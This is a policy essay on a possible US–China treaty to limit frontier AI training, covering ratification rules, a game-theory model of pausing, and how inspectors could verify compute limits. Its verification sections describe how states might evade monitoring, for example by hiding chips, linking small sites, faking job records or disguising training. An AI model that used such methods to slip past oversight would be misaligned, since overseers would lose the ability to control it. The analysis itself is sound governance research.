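The nuclear test ban treaty can't enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it. Its negotiators listed every state that had taken part in the final talks and possessed a nuclear reactor. This ensured that no plausible nuclear power could stay free while the rest were bound, but it also gave each of the 44 a veto. India was listed although it had made clear that it would not sign. The United States and China signed but never ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. An AI treaty that required ratification by every country that had large data centres or made essential chip equipment would probably be blocked in the same way. The test ban has still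 been of some use. Its monitoring stations are operating, and only North Korea has carried out a declared nuclear test since 1998. But the treaty's short-notice inspections can't begin until it enters into force.

A simple count of states has the opposite fault, because 50 or 65 countries could bring an AI treaty into force even if none of them develops frontier AI. That is roughly what happened with the ban on nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention used a count successfully because the great powers had helped to write it and had reasons to join before it took effect. States that joined late risked missing the first choice of seats and inspectors' jobs, and their chemical companies faced trade restrictions. A count might work for AI too, but only after the United States and China had largely agreed on the text.

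The Montreal Protocol's condition looks more attractive, since it counts states by their share of the problem. For AI, the equivalent would be a share of the world's computing capacity. But most AI chips are in the United States, so a treaty could meet such a condition without China. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States had 70 per cent of the capacity and China 15. A threshold of two-thirds would then let the treaty enter into force with only the United States and a few small partners. To require both the United States and China, the drafters would have to set the threshold above 85 per cent. They would also need reliable figures for chips that some governments keep secret, and a rule for chips that a company in one country rents in another.

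The NPT's condition for entry into force seems the best model. It required ratification by the few states without which the treaty would have been pointless, plus any forty others. An AI treaty could require the United States, China and, say, any twenty others. Either of the two could then stop the treaty from taking effect, but in practice each can do that already. It would be harder to decide whether to name Taiwan, which is not a UN member and which China claims, or the Netherlands. It would be safer to leave both off the list and deal with chip supplies separately. For Taiwan, Scher and colleagues suggest copying its position under the NPT, where it is not a party but has declared itself bound by the principles and accepts international inspections under an arrangement with the United States.

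### Making membership worth more than staying out

Treaties can also put countries that refuse to join at a disadvantage. The Montreal Protocol required its members to stop importing ozone-damaging chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. As more countries joined, companies in non-member states lost more of their market, so the pressure on the remaining countries grew. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly restricts trade with non-members in chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses. The Montreal Protocol also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund had been agreed.

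Scher and colleagues' draft would go further by barring non-parties from owning or operating AI chips that, if unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence. Parties would deny these states the chips and the equipment to make them. States that joined would receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If that did not persuade a reluctant state, the parties could impose economic sanctions and, as a last resort, use force.

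These measures would be powerful because so few companies make the chips. Nearly every country buys all its chips from abroad, and the United States, China and the main manufacturers could cut off that supply if they acted together. A country that refused to join would give up access to AI today to keep the right to build a frontier model that it has no prospect of building, so most governments would surely join.

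The same measures wouldn't bring in either of the two leaders. Chinese companies have worked under American export controls for years, and DeepSeek is trying to move to chips made by Huawei. Denying chips to China is therefore no longer much of a threat, but relaxing the controls would be a substantial inducement. Washington could offer to sell China more advanced chips for data centres that inspectors monitored. It would have to believe that the monitoring worked and accept a smaller lead.

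The terms of access to AI would also have to appeal to poorer countries. Barnett recommends that governments limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to use chips remotely through large cloud providers. This would make chips much easier to track, and a ministry of health could still run the software it needed. But the provider could cut off access, and a government that already resents foreign monopolies may not consider a revocable subscription a fair exchange. Guaranteed supply, or data centres owned jointly by several countries, would probably be more persuasive.

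### A model of the decision to pause

Inducements and penalties are based on the assumption that states would otherwise prefer to race. Many critics think this preference makes any moratorium hopeless, because each state gains by continuing when the others stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to dispute this. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

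Their model has two players, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. A state that races moves faster but, if it wins, has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it has built. A state that pauses moves more slowly but safely. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that stays in control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything. A loss of control costs both players C, which can be greater than the whole value of winning. The chance of winning depends on the size of the lead and on σ, the uncertainty about how far a lead decides the result. A player's expected payoff is:

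P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the player's own level of safety and r is the rival's. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

One case that Roussel and colleagues examine has two equally matched states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and there is no risk of catastrophe. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent but creates a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe, so racing benefits it only if C is below about 1.6. The holdout problem arises when the rival is already racing. Pausing would then cut a state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent but reduce the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent, so the state would pause only if C were above about 8.9.

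The paper distinguishes four "strategic worlds" by which combinations of choices neither state would want to depart from. The table uses the paper's formulas to give the values of C that produce each world, both for equal rivals and for a Frontrunner with an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states made the same choice.

| World | What the states do | Equal rivals | Large lead |
|---|---|---|---|
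| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A treaty would be most useful in the world of Trust, where both governments would rather pause together than race, but each will pause only if it expects the other to. Inspections could give them that confidence. In Preemption, a treaty would fail because each side would want to break it. In Safe Harmony, the two governments would hardly need one.

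In the model, a larger lead makes the Frontrunner readier to pause but the Laggard less willing, because a state that is far behind has little chance of winning unless it races. The level of fear at which both could settle on a pause is 3.6 in the large-lead column, up from 1.6. Some Americans argue that the United States should get further ahead before slowing down. If the model is roughly right, doing so would make China harder to persuade.

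Sharing the benefits of AI makes a pause easier to sustain. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of a safe win, so that W fell to 0.7, equal rivals could sustain a pause at C = 0.8 instead of 1.6. A credible promise to share medicines, software and computing capacity might therefore be as effective as a threat in persuading rivals to pause.

The paper shows that racing need not be in a state's interest, which answers critics who say it always is. It doesn't show that states are close to wanting a pause, and several of its assumptions favour one. In the model, pausing removes all risk, and one of the states still builds superintelligence and collects the prize. A real moratorium might last for decades, and no state would collect the prize in that time. The model also assumes that neither state can pretend to pause while racing, and that both consider catastrophe equally bad. Roussel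 and colleagues list other simplifications, including the single round of play and the absence of elections and competing domestic interests. They expect more players to make pausing less attractive.

The link between speed and danger matters even more. In the formulas, a state gains more speed by racing when it accepts more risk, so a government that thought racing carried only a 1 per cent risk would also have to think that racing gained it very little. If racing at a 1 per cent risk instead brought the same speed advantage as before, equal rivals would both pause only when C exceeded about 38. Much of the result therefore depends on the 15 per cent figure, which comes from surveys of AI researchers whose answers vary widely.

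Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, and the new safety institutes in Britain and the United States. But Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and his recent remarks suggest that he does not think a loss of control would do very much harm.

### Why Washington and Beijing refuse limits

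In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that need watching, according to VOA. He vowed not to permit rules that "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology". If AI is almost completely good, then limiting it mostly destroys value, and an international body that enforces the limit takes decisions away from American voters for little benefit. Some members of Congress disagree. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, but her party doesn't control the White House.

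Officials and experts who worry more about the technology often cite China as their reason for continuing to develop it. Several people in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would put the United States further ahead, making it more comfortable with slowing down. Qian thinks this anxiety about China comes less from measured capabilities than from a feeling that China must have some other advantage. He warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of development.

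The Chinese government accepts AI regulation in principle, but objects to limits that would hold some countries back. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's domestic rules as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models, and finds that they have not dramatically slowed innovation. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that obstruct other countries' development. Chinese leaders have also spoken publicly against "new historical injustices" in AI, as mtslive notes. If a cap were agreed while American companies lead and American export controls remain, the Chinese government could see it as an attempt to keep China permanently in second place.

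The American and Chinese governments would both have reasons to object to the MIRI draft. China could object that American companies would keep the better models, because existing models could keep running, while the tight limit on further training would stop Chinese companies from catching up. The United States would lose the use of its main advantage, its much larger stock of chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up the American lead. Each government would also fear that the other was cheating undetected. A narrower treaty, such as one against releasing models that help amateurs make pathogens, would avoid most of these objections.

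### The case against any such treaty

Some people would oppose a strict treaty even if both governments were willing. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, argues that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". A moratorium that included China would remove only the last of these objections.

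Delay could do great harm. If more capable general models would speed up the discovery of medicines, people will die during a long moratorium who would otherwise have lived. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement gives up beneficial capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They would limit these losses by keeping today's models available and exempting specialised systems, including medical ones. Whether the remaining loss is justified depends almost entirely on the probability of catastrophe. At the 10 per cent chance of extinction that they use for illustration, the loss is easy to justify. For someone who thinks the danger is thousands of times smaller, a halt lasting decades would be among the most harmful mistakes a government could make.

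Pointing to extinction is a weaker answer to the objection about power, because a bad regime could also last a long time. Under the MIRI draft, officials would oversee nearly all large collections of AI chips, approve training runs, decide which research was too dangerous to permit and track the people able to do it. A council of two governments, one of them authoritarian, would have authority over these officials, and the citizens of other countries could not remove it. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow mandates, transparency and control by several countries at once. They mainly reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of a superintelligence, with few checks on them.

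That reply works if somebody is likely to build a superintelligence that its owners can control. If nobody is close to doing so, the treaty would concentrate power without preventing a greater concentration. A ban on a few specific capabilities would need a smaller apparatus, but somebody would still need the authority to test private companies' models and keep some off the market.

Barnett proposes that undecided governments take the more modest course of tracking chips, keeping their manufacture concentrated in a few places and developing ways to monitor them. This would place some limits on sales of chips and chip-making equipment but would not halt AI development. Barnett argues that this would require relatively small sacrifices now, and that restraint will require larger ones as companies invest on the assumption of continued progress and the public comes to depend on AI. Opponents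 of a treaty might reasonably suspect that a government with the means to restrict AI development would eventually use them. But some of these opponents already want the US government to know where advanced chips go, because export controls can't work without that information.

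## Verifying a limit on large training runs

If the United States and China agreed to forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft, each would want evidence that the other was complying. Neither could get it by examining the other's products, since a developer might never release a forbidden model. Most proposals therefore have inspectors track AI chips, which are harder to hide than code or data and, unlike electricity, have few other uses.

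The most detailed account of how this might work is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND that had not yet been peer reviewed. They interviewed 18 experts and reduced an inspector's job to confirming four claims about a country: it ran the computations it reported, those computations followed the rules, its known data centres ran no other large computations, and it has no large stock of unreported chips. If all four are true, the country can't have done a large forbidden training run. But a country can cheat if just one false claim goes unnoticed, so the system is about as reliable as its check on the claim that is easiest to fake.

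### How many chips a violation takes

At the 40 per cent of peak speed assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Reaching 10^24 operations therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, where a chip-day is one H100 working for one day. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would need to reach 10^24 operations and the draft's two lower thresholds.

| H100s | 10^22 (developer needs permission) | 10^23 (limit on further training of existing models) | 10^24 (limit on new models) |
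|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The last column shows why the draft by Scher and colleagues would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Someone with 16 chips would have to run them for five years to reach 10^24, without a long breakdown and without anyone reporting them. The rule gives much less protection at the lower thresholds, because the same chips could take an existing model past its limit in six months. To prevent that, the parties would have to rely on national laws and on people reporting what they knew.

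The rule also depends on small sites staying separate. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 chips spread across sixty-odd sites would cost around $30 million. An owner who could link them without losing much speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training across distant sites with little loss. If that assumption is correct, inspectors need to know who controls small groups of chips as well as where the large ones are.

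### Declaring chips and data centres

The parties would begin by telling each other where their AI chips are and who owns them. This is less sensitive than reporting what the chips do. An enemy could use the locations to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Inspectors could check such a list today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech procedure in which inspectors visit each data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could skip buildings whose chips aren't suited to AI, a distinction American export controls already make. Skipping sites with only a few thousand AI chips would be riskier, because several of these sites could train a large model together.

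Checking chips' locations remotely needs more development. A chip could show roughly where it is by answering messages from servers around the world, since a very quick reply can't have come from far away. The chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted that key could make a different machine answer in its place. Existing chips probably don't protect their keys well enough against a government that possesses the chip. Counting chips in person is slower and more intrusive, but it doesn't depend on the chips' security.

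### Finding what nobody declared

The checks described so far would not catch a country that accurately declared half its chips and hid the rest. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes requiring the leading chip producers to hand over their production and sales records and comparing these with each country's declarations. If the records showed two million H100s going to a country that declared 1.9 million, inspectors would ask about the other 100,000, which could perform 10^24 operations in seven hours. Many discrepancies would have ordinary explanations, such as breakage or resale. Governments with authority over the manufacturers could start this comparison now, although sales records reveal little about chips that are smuggled after they are sold.

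Satellite images and electricity use are better at revealing a frontier developer's data centre than one just big enough to break this limit. A thousand H100s draw perhaps one or two megawatts, no more than many factories do. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, financial audits and public information only as supplements, because a determined state could hide a data centre from all of them. Hiding it would still create other risks of exposure. A state that built under water, for instance, would have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and the company's staff might talk.

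For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. Under the MIRI draft, intelligence agencies and police forces in the member countries would share information to locate chips already sold, supported by compulsory reporting and challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of a site that another party suspects). Physical access can resolve doubts about a particular building, but only after someone has come to suspect it.

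Employees might report a secret training run. Baker and colleagues propose letting staff see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared. They also propose regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, so that a government could not easily silence someone who wanted to speak. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards might also help. None of these measures needs new technology, and large projects employ many potential informants. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a secret run of 10^24 operations would need far fewer people, and the number would fall further as AI takes over more of the programming. An employee who reported her own government might also face prosecution at home, even if the treaty included protections for whistleblowers.

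### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track than old ones because inspectors could register each chip as it leaves the factory and later confirm that it is where its owner claims. Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction. They suggest using serial numbers that are hard to counterfeit and perhaps exempting people who buy only a few chips.

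Inspectors could probably detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that puts Nvidia's 2024 shipments of H100s at up to 2 million. The 1,000 chips that could reach 10^24 operations in a month would be one in 2,000 of these. If those 1,000 were missing and inspectors asked to see 6,000 registered chips chosen at random, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that the sample included at least one missing chip. Checking 6,000 chips is manageable when most chips are in large data centres. But the calculation assumes that the register is complete and that an owner can't produce a convincing substitute for a missing chip.

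Both assumptions are weakest for chips that buyers acquired before tracking began. A complete register would also require China to admit inspectors to the factories that make Huawei's chips, and Taiwan to admit them to the factories that make Nvidia's.

A more ambitious idea is to build chips that stop working properly unless they regularly receive a fresh licence, which would soon make stolen or hidden chips useless. This requires better protection against tampering than manufacturers have yet achieved. It would also let whoever issued the licences shut down a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any refusal, or letting the other side see the licences but not withhold them. Cameras and repeated counts can serve some of the same purposes without giving anyone the power to shut down a rival's data centres.

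### Establishing what the chips are doing

Once the chips are in monitored sites, inspectors have to find out whether the chips are running existing models, which the MIRI draft allows, or training new ones. Power use provides some of the evidence, since training a model and running one place different demands on a chip. Scher and Thiergart expected telling the two apart to be difficult if a government was trying to disguise its work, though perhaps feasible if inspectors could see the code for a while and learn what each kind of job looks like.

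*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current in Nvidia H200 chips, including some made while training was hidden inside a job declared as serving users. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) covers physical measurements more broadly. Hidden training is the right thing to test for, but a government would probably go to greater lengths to hide it than researchers can in an experiment. Even good laboratory results would therefore need testing by people with the resources and motive to defeat the method.

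Scher and Thiergart prefer making large-scale training impractical to merely detecting it. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates, while a chip that answers users' questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to everything outside. This would need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would never have to see any code. However, it works better for a higher threshold than MIRI's, because a group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP on its own in about seven and a half months. The groups would have to be smaller, or inspectors would have to check them every few months.

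A third possibility is for the data centre to keep a record of every job. Inspectors would rerun random pieces on a computer both sides trusted, to see whether they got roughly the same results. They would then add up the declared work and check that too little chip time remained for a forbidden run. In a month, a data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 300,000 chip-days, and inspectors would have to account for more than nine-tenths of them to rule out a run of 10^24 operations. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99 per cent. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheat might also invent plausible records of work that never took place, and the tests for detecting fake records need more research.

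Inspectors could also monitor the data entering and leaving a group of chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a tap on every cable between the group and the outside world. Each tap would compute a short digital fingerprint of the data passing through it. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but an auditor could later ask the data centre for a sample of the original data and use the fingerprint to check that it hadn't been altered. The aim is to make it infeasible to send the results of undeclared work out through the cables. The design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust, which is useful when each suspects the other's manufacturers. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

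The most direct evidence would come from the chips. Some, including the H100, have a secure area that can run a program without revealing its data to the chip's owner, and can sign a statement of what ran there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that current versions don't support work spread over several AI chips, so they can't certify a large training run. Security is also a problem. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a highly certified Intel security device, and count 55 flaws revealed in 2024 in comparable technology from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after a chip has left the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

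### Putting inspectors inside the companies

AI Frontiers argues that governments could do without most of this technology if the United States and China placed inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have physical access to the premises and read-only access to the companies' code, internal messages and records of computing jobs. They could question employees and use AI systems to search the records for suspicious activity. According to AI Frontiers, much of the monitoring system already exists, because most AI companies log their experiments and record their employees' screens and keystrokes.

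This would probably work well against a company cheating without its government's knowledge, but a cheating government could order the company to falsify its records or move the project elsewhere. Inspectors could catch some of this by comparing the records with what they saw in the data hall, and by visiting data centres during construction to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do with new facilities. For projects elsewhere, AI Frontiers also relies on tracking the chips.

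AI Frontiers compares its proposal with the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. Those inspections show that rivals can accept foreigners in very sensitive places. But inspectors could learn a great deal about how to build an AI company's model by reading its code, while counting warheads teaches them little about how to build a warhead.

### Comparing six kinds of evidence

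Baker and colleagues sort the methods into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, once fully developed, could on its own check all four claims about a country's chips.

| Layer | What it could detect | How it could fail | Readiness, as of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A mismatch between the declared job and the code, data or model a chip used | Flawed or sabotaged chips | Some features exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
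| Network taps | Traffic between chips that doesn't fit the declared job | Encrypted traffic, or taps too far from the chips | Basic taps could fit existing chips; the best need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors, with partial reruns | More power or time than the declared work needs | Violations smaller than the margin of error | Needs new tests, sensors and trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an employee knows and will report | A small, loyal team | Usable with little preparation |
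| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | People who lie well | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and communications | Good counter-intelligence | Agencies already do this work |

The layers can make up for one another's weaknesses. Sensors can detect a violation even when a loyal workforce conceals it. A state that wanted to weaken the security features in its chips would need people to design the flaw and get it into production, and any of them could report it. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that a change to a chip's design normally requires several levels of approval, so quite a few employees would know. If three independent checks each missed a violation half the time, all three would miss it only one time in eight.

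Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which seems somewhat overstated. A state that kept a project to a few carefully chosen people would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work at once. The chip features, taps and sensors are more varied, but all need equipment that both sides trust. It may be safer to treat the layers as two broad kinds of evidence, human and technical, with some useful variety within each.

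A more serious difficulty is that a developer could exceed a limit as low as MIRI's with relatively few chips. Baker and colleagues designed their system to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, but even 2,000 H100s running for 60 days would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times MIRI's limit of 10^24. Baker and colleagues expect methods that observe chips from outside to work best where it is acceptable for a fairly small share of computing to go unexplained. In a large data centre, that share could easily contain a run of 10^24 operations, so verifying MIRI's limit would take considerably better technology than they require.

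### How long the missing technology would take

Published estimates of how soon verification could work appear to disagree. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until research advances substantially, and give no date. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would need special-purpose devices in data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to analyse the evidence. Scher and Thiergart also think most methods need years of work. But they think many agreements could be verified even at short notice, given enough political will, because inspectors with physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. According to AI Frontiers, the United States and China could begin whenever they liked.

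Most of the disagreement is about secrecy. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work and that verification must protect their secrets. AI Frontiers would let inspectors see nearly everything inside a company. Both could be right. Governments could detect large violations fairly soon if they exposed a great deal to each other, and after several years of research they might be able to do so while exposing much less.

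Developing verification hardware takes funded engineering work. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of monitoring device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. The device, a type of flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case. It could compare a chip's memory with the job the chip's owner declared. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for this line of research in 2024, with another $2–10 million expected in 2025 for related hardware. Even the highest total, $14.1 million, would buy only about 450 H100s at the price in the MIRI draft. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing.

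### Keeping commercial and military secrets

A foreign inspector might copy model weights and training methods, which are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. The data centre being inspected might also be used to process intelligence reports or plan military operations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verifying their agreement could leak sensitive information, and a government that feared such leaks might refuse inspections even if it intended to obey the limit.

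AI Frontiers replies that these secrets already leak, because employees change companies and publish research, and governments can bribe insiders or break into networks. They do, but spies get only part of what they want and risk exposure, whereas the proposed inspectors would be entitled to read almost everything. Training methods would be less valuable while a treaty prevented anyone from using them on a large scale. But if the treaty collapsed, China would keep what its inspectors had learned, and the United States might lose its lead. The argument about leaks also doesn't apply to military secrets, which governments guard much more carefully than companies guard theirs.

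Some safeguards are familiar from nuclear arms control, where officials of the inspected country have accompanied inspectors for decades. Negotiators could similarly agree in advance which rooms inspectors may enter and which questions they may ask in interviews. Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI facilities away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors are less likely to learn about those sites by accident.

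The most important technical safeguard would be a trusted computing cluster, a small data centre for testing confidential models and records. Under Baker and colleagues' arrangement, the inspecting side would supply and secure the computers, so the other side couldn't fake the result. The inspected side would control the building and everything that left it, including people and radio signals. The cluster could test a company's model and perhaps release only the word "compliant" or "non-compliant". A secure area inside a chip could do something similar without a special building. Britain's AI Security Institute has used this chip technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to evaluate AI confidentially, but the pilot didn't have to withstand a hostile government.

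Monitoring devices might themselves contain hidden equipment for espionage or sabotage. To reduce this risk, Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, published designs that both sides have examined, keeping the devices off the internet, and taking apart a random sample. They also suggest using AI auditors, whose memory the parties could erase after each inspection, but warn that it's unclear when AI systems will be reliable enough for this.

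Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of these technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. The trusted cluster and the mutually vetted monitoring devices still need trials against skilled opponents, and an AI auditor would need them even more. A first agreement could rely less on these technologies by starting with the checks that reveal least. Inspectors can count chips, monitor the entrances and limit the connections between groups of chips without reading any code. They could ask to see more only if the counts or an informant's report justified it.

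### Who would send the inspectors

Inspectors could come from the two rival governments or from an international body. Both arrangements have worked for nuclear weapons. American and Soviet officials inspected each other's forces directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. A company might worry less about theft if the inspectors came from neither rival. But Baker and colleagues expect an international body to take longer to set up, and it would have no spies of its own, so it would depend on governments for many of its leads. They also suggest a compromise, where a national inspection office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would check on each other independently, alongside the international body. This seems sensible, since neither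 government is likely to give up its own sources.

US and Chinese experts have begun to discuss safeguards modelled on nuclear arms control. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported recommendations from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who take part in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Sisson wants only humans to be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. These measures would not require inspections or give either government information about the other's training runs.

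The paper by Shih and colleagues, published on 24 November with American, Chinese and other contributors, distinguishes between verification that relies on oversight, on technical proof and on infrastructure. It also discusses how the United States and China could conduct research on such methods that both would trust. Joint research would be a useful place to start, because neither government would have to accept a limit first. Engineers in each country have little reason to trust a monitoring device that the other designed alone, so a device that both had tried to break would be more useful to negotiators than a technically better one from either side.

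## Verifying what chip counts do not show

If inspectors found every AI chip in the United States and China and accounted for every hour each one ran, they would know how much computing went into each model. That would be enough to verify a limit on training compute. But people want the limit because of what models can do, and the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year. Developers can also improve an existing model by training it further or running it longer on each problem, and once they publish its weights, anyone else can do the same. Chip counts could not verify an outright ban on a capability, which would require testing the model itself.

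### The same ability from fewer chips

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. Barnett cites that work and later estimates by Ho and by Scher, and gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold. The range is wide partly because nobody can observe the rate directly. Analysts have to compare the computing that went into models of similar ability from different years. The result depends on which tests define "similar", and on whether better training data counts as a better method.

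The MIRI draft lets people keep 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. The table shows how long they would need, after some years of progress, to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 operations today.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
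|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 20 months | 200 days | 67 days |
| Sixfold | 10 months | 50 days | 8 days |
| Sixtyfold | 30 days | 12 hours | 12 minutes |

The sixtyfold rate seems unlikely to last three years, but even one year of it would make the 16-chip rule nearly useless. The starting point is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use faster, less precise arithmetic, and get two years instead of five. Three years of threefold annual progress would reduce the two years to 27 days.

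To keep the original level of protection, governments would have to lower the chip limit as fast as methods improved. At the threefold rate, the limit would fall to a single H100 in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary home computers to become dangerous eventually, and they think monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

A hobbyist will not necessarily be able to build a dangerous model within three years. People were already using dozens of models trained with more than 10^24 operations when MIRI wrote its draft. Suppose that the danger begins instead with a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. Sixteen H100s would need almost 500 years to train it. After three years of threefold annual progress, they would still need 18 years, or a little over two at the sixfold rate. How long the rule stays useful therefore depends on the rate of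 progress and on how much training makes a model dangerous, and nobody knows either figure well.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals about two years' progress at once. Another such discovery would shorten the five years to about eight months, perhaps with little warning. But researchers often need large experiments to find out whether a new method works, and a treaty would stop many of those, so progress might well be slower than it has been without one.

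### More from models that already exist

The MIRI draft limits further training of existing models but has no comparable limit on inference. Many current models reason in steps before answering, and they can often solve harder problems if they run for longer. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists release new 'four as' framework to tackle key ethical challenges*, Kirti Prakash and Ian van der Linde of Anglia Ruskin University argue that significant gains now come from better inference, memory, tool use and coordination between AI agents, without anyone training a new frontier model. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure these gains. If they are even partly right, capabilities would keep rising for some time after a treaty froze training.

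Very heavy inference needs many chips, and Barnett notes that these might all be in data centres that inspectors already monitor. But if some inference were dangerous, inspectors would have to distinguish inference from training and also pick out forbidden work, such as designing a pathogen, from an enormous number of ordinary requests. Alternatively, they could confirm that the chips were running only approved models by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights with a list. That would be less intrusive, because they would not need to read anybody's requests. The approach would fail if an approved model turned out to be dangerous when given better tools or run for long enough.

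The most worrying case is a model that can do AI research. It would do this research through inference, which a training limit wouldn't restrict, and its discoveries would reduce the computing needed to train its successor. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of much of this. That judgment is now more than a year old. Barnett describes AI companies as racing to automate their own research. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei called for legislation to include "a speed limit on recursive self-improvement" (AI that improves AI), as quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

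### Weights that nobody can take back

The weights of the largest openly published models take up only about one terabyte, according to Barnett, and a finished model needs only a few chips to run. MIRI chose the 16-chip allowance because it is too small for serious training, but it is probably large enough to run a frontier model. Someone who had downloaded a dangerous model could therefore use it at home without breaking any rule about chips.

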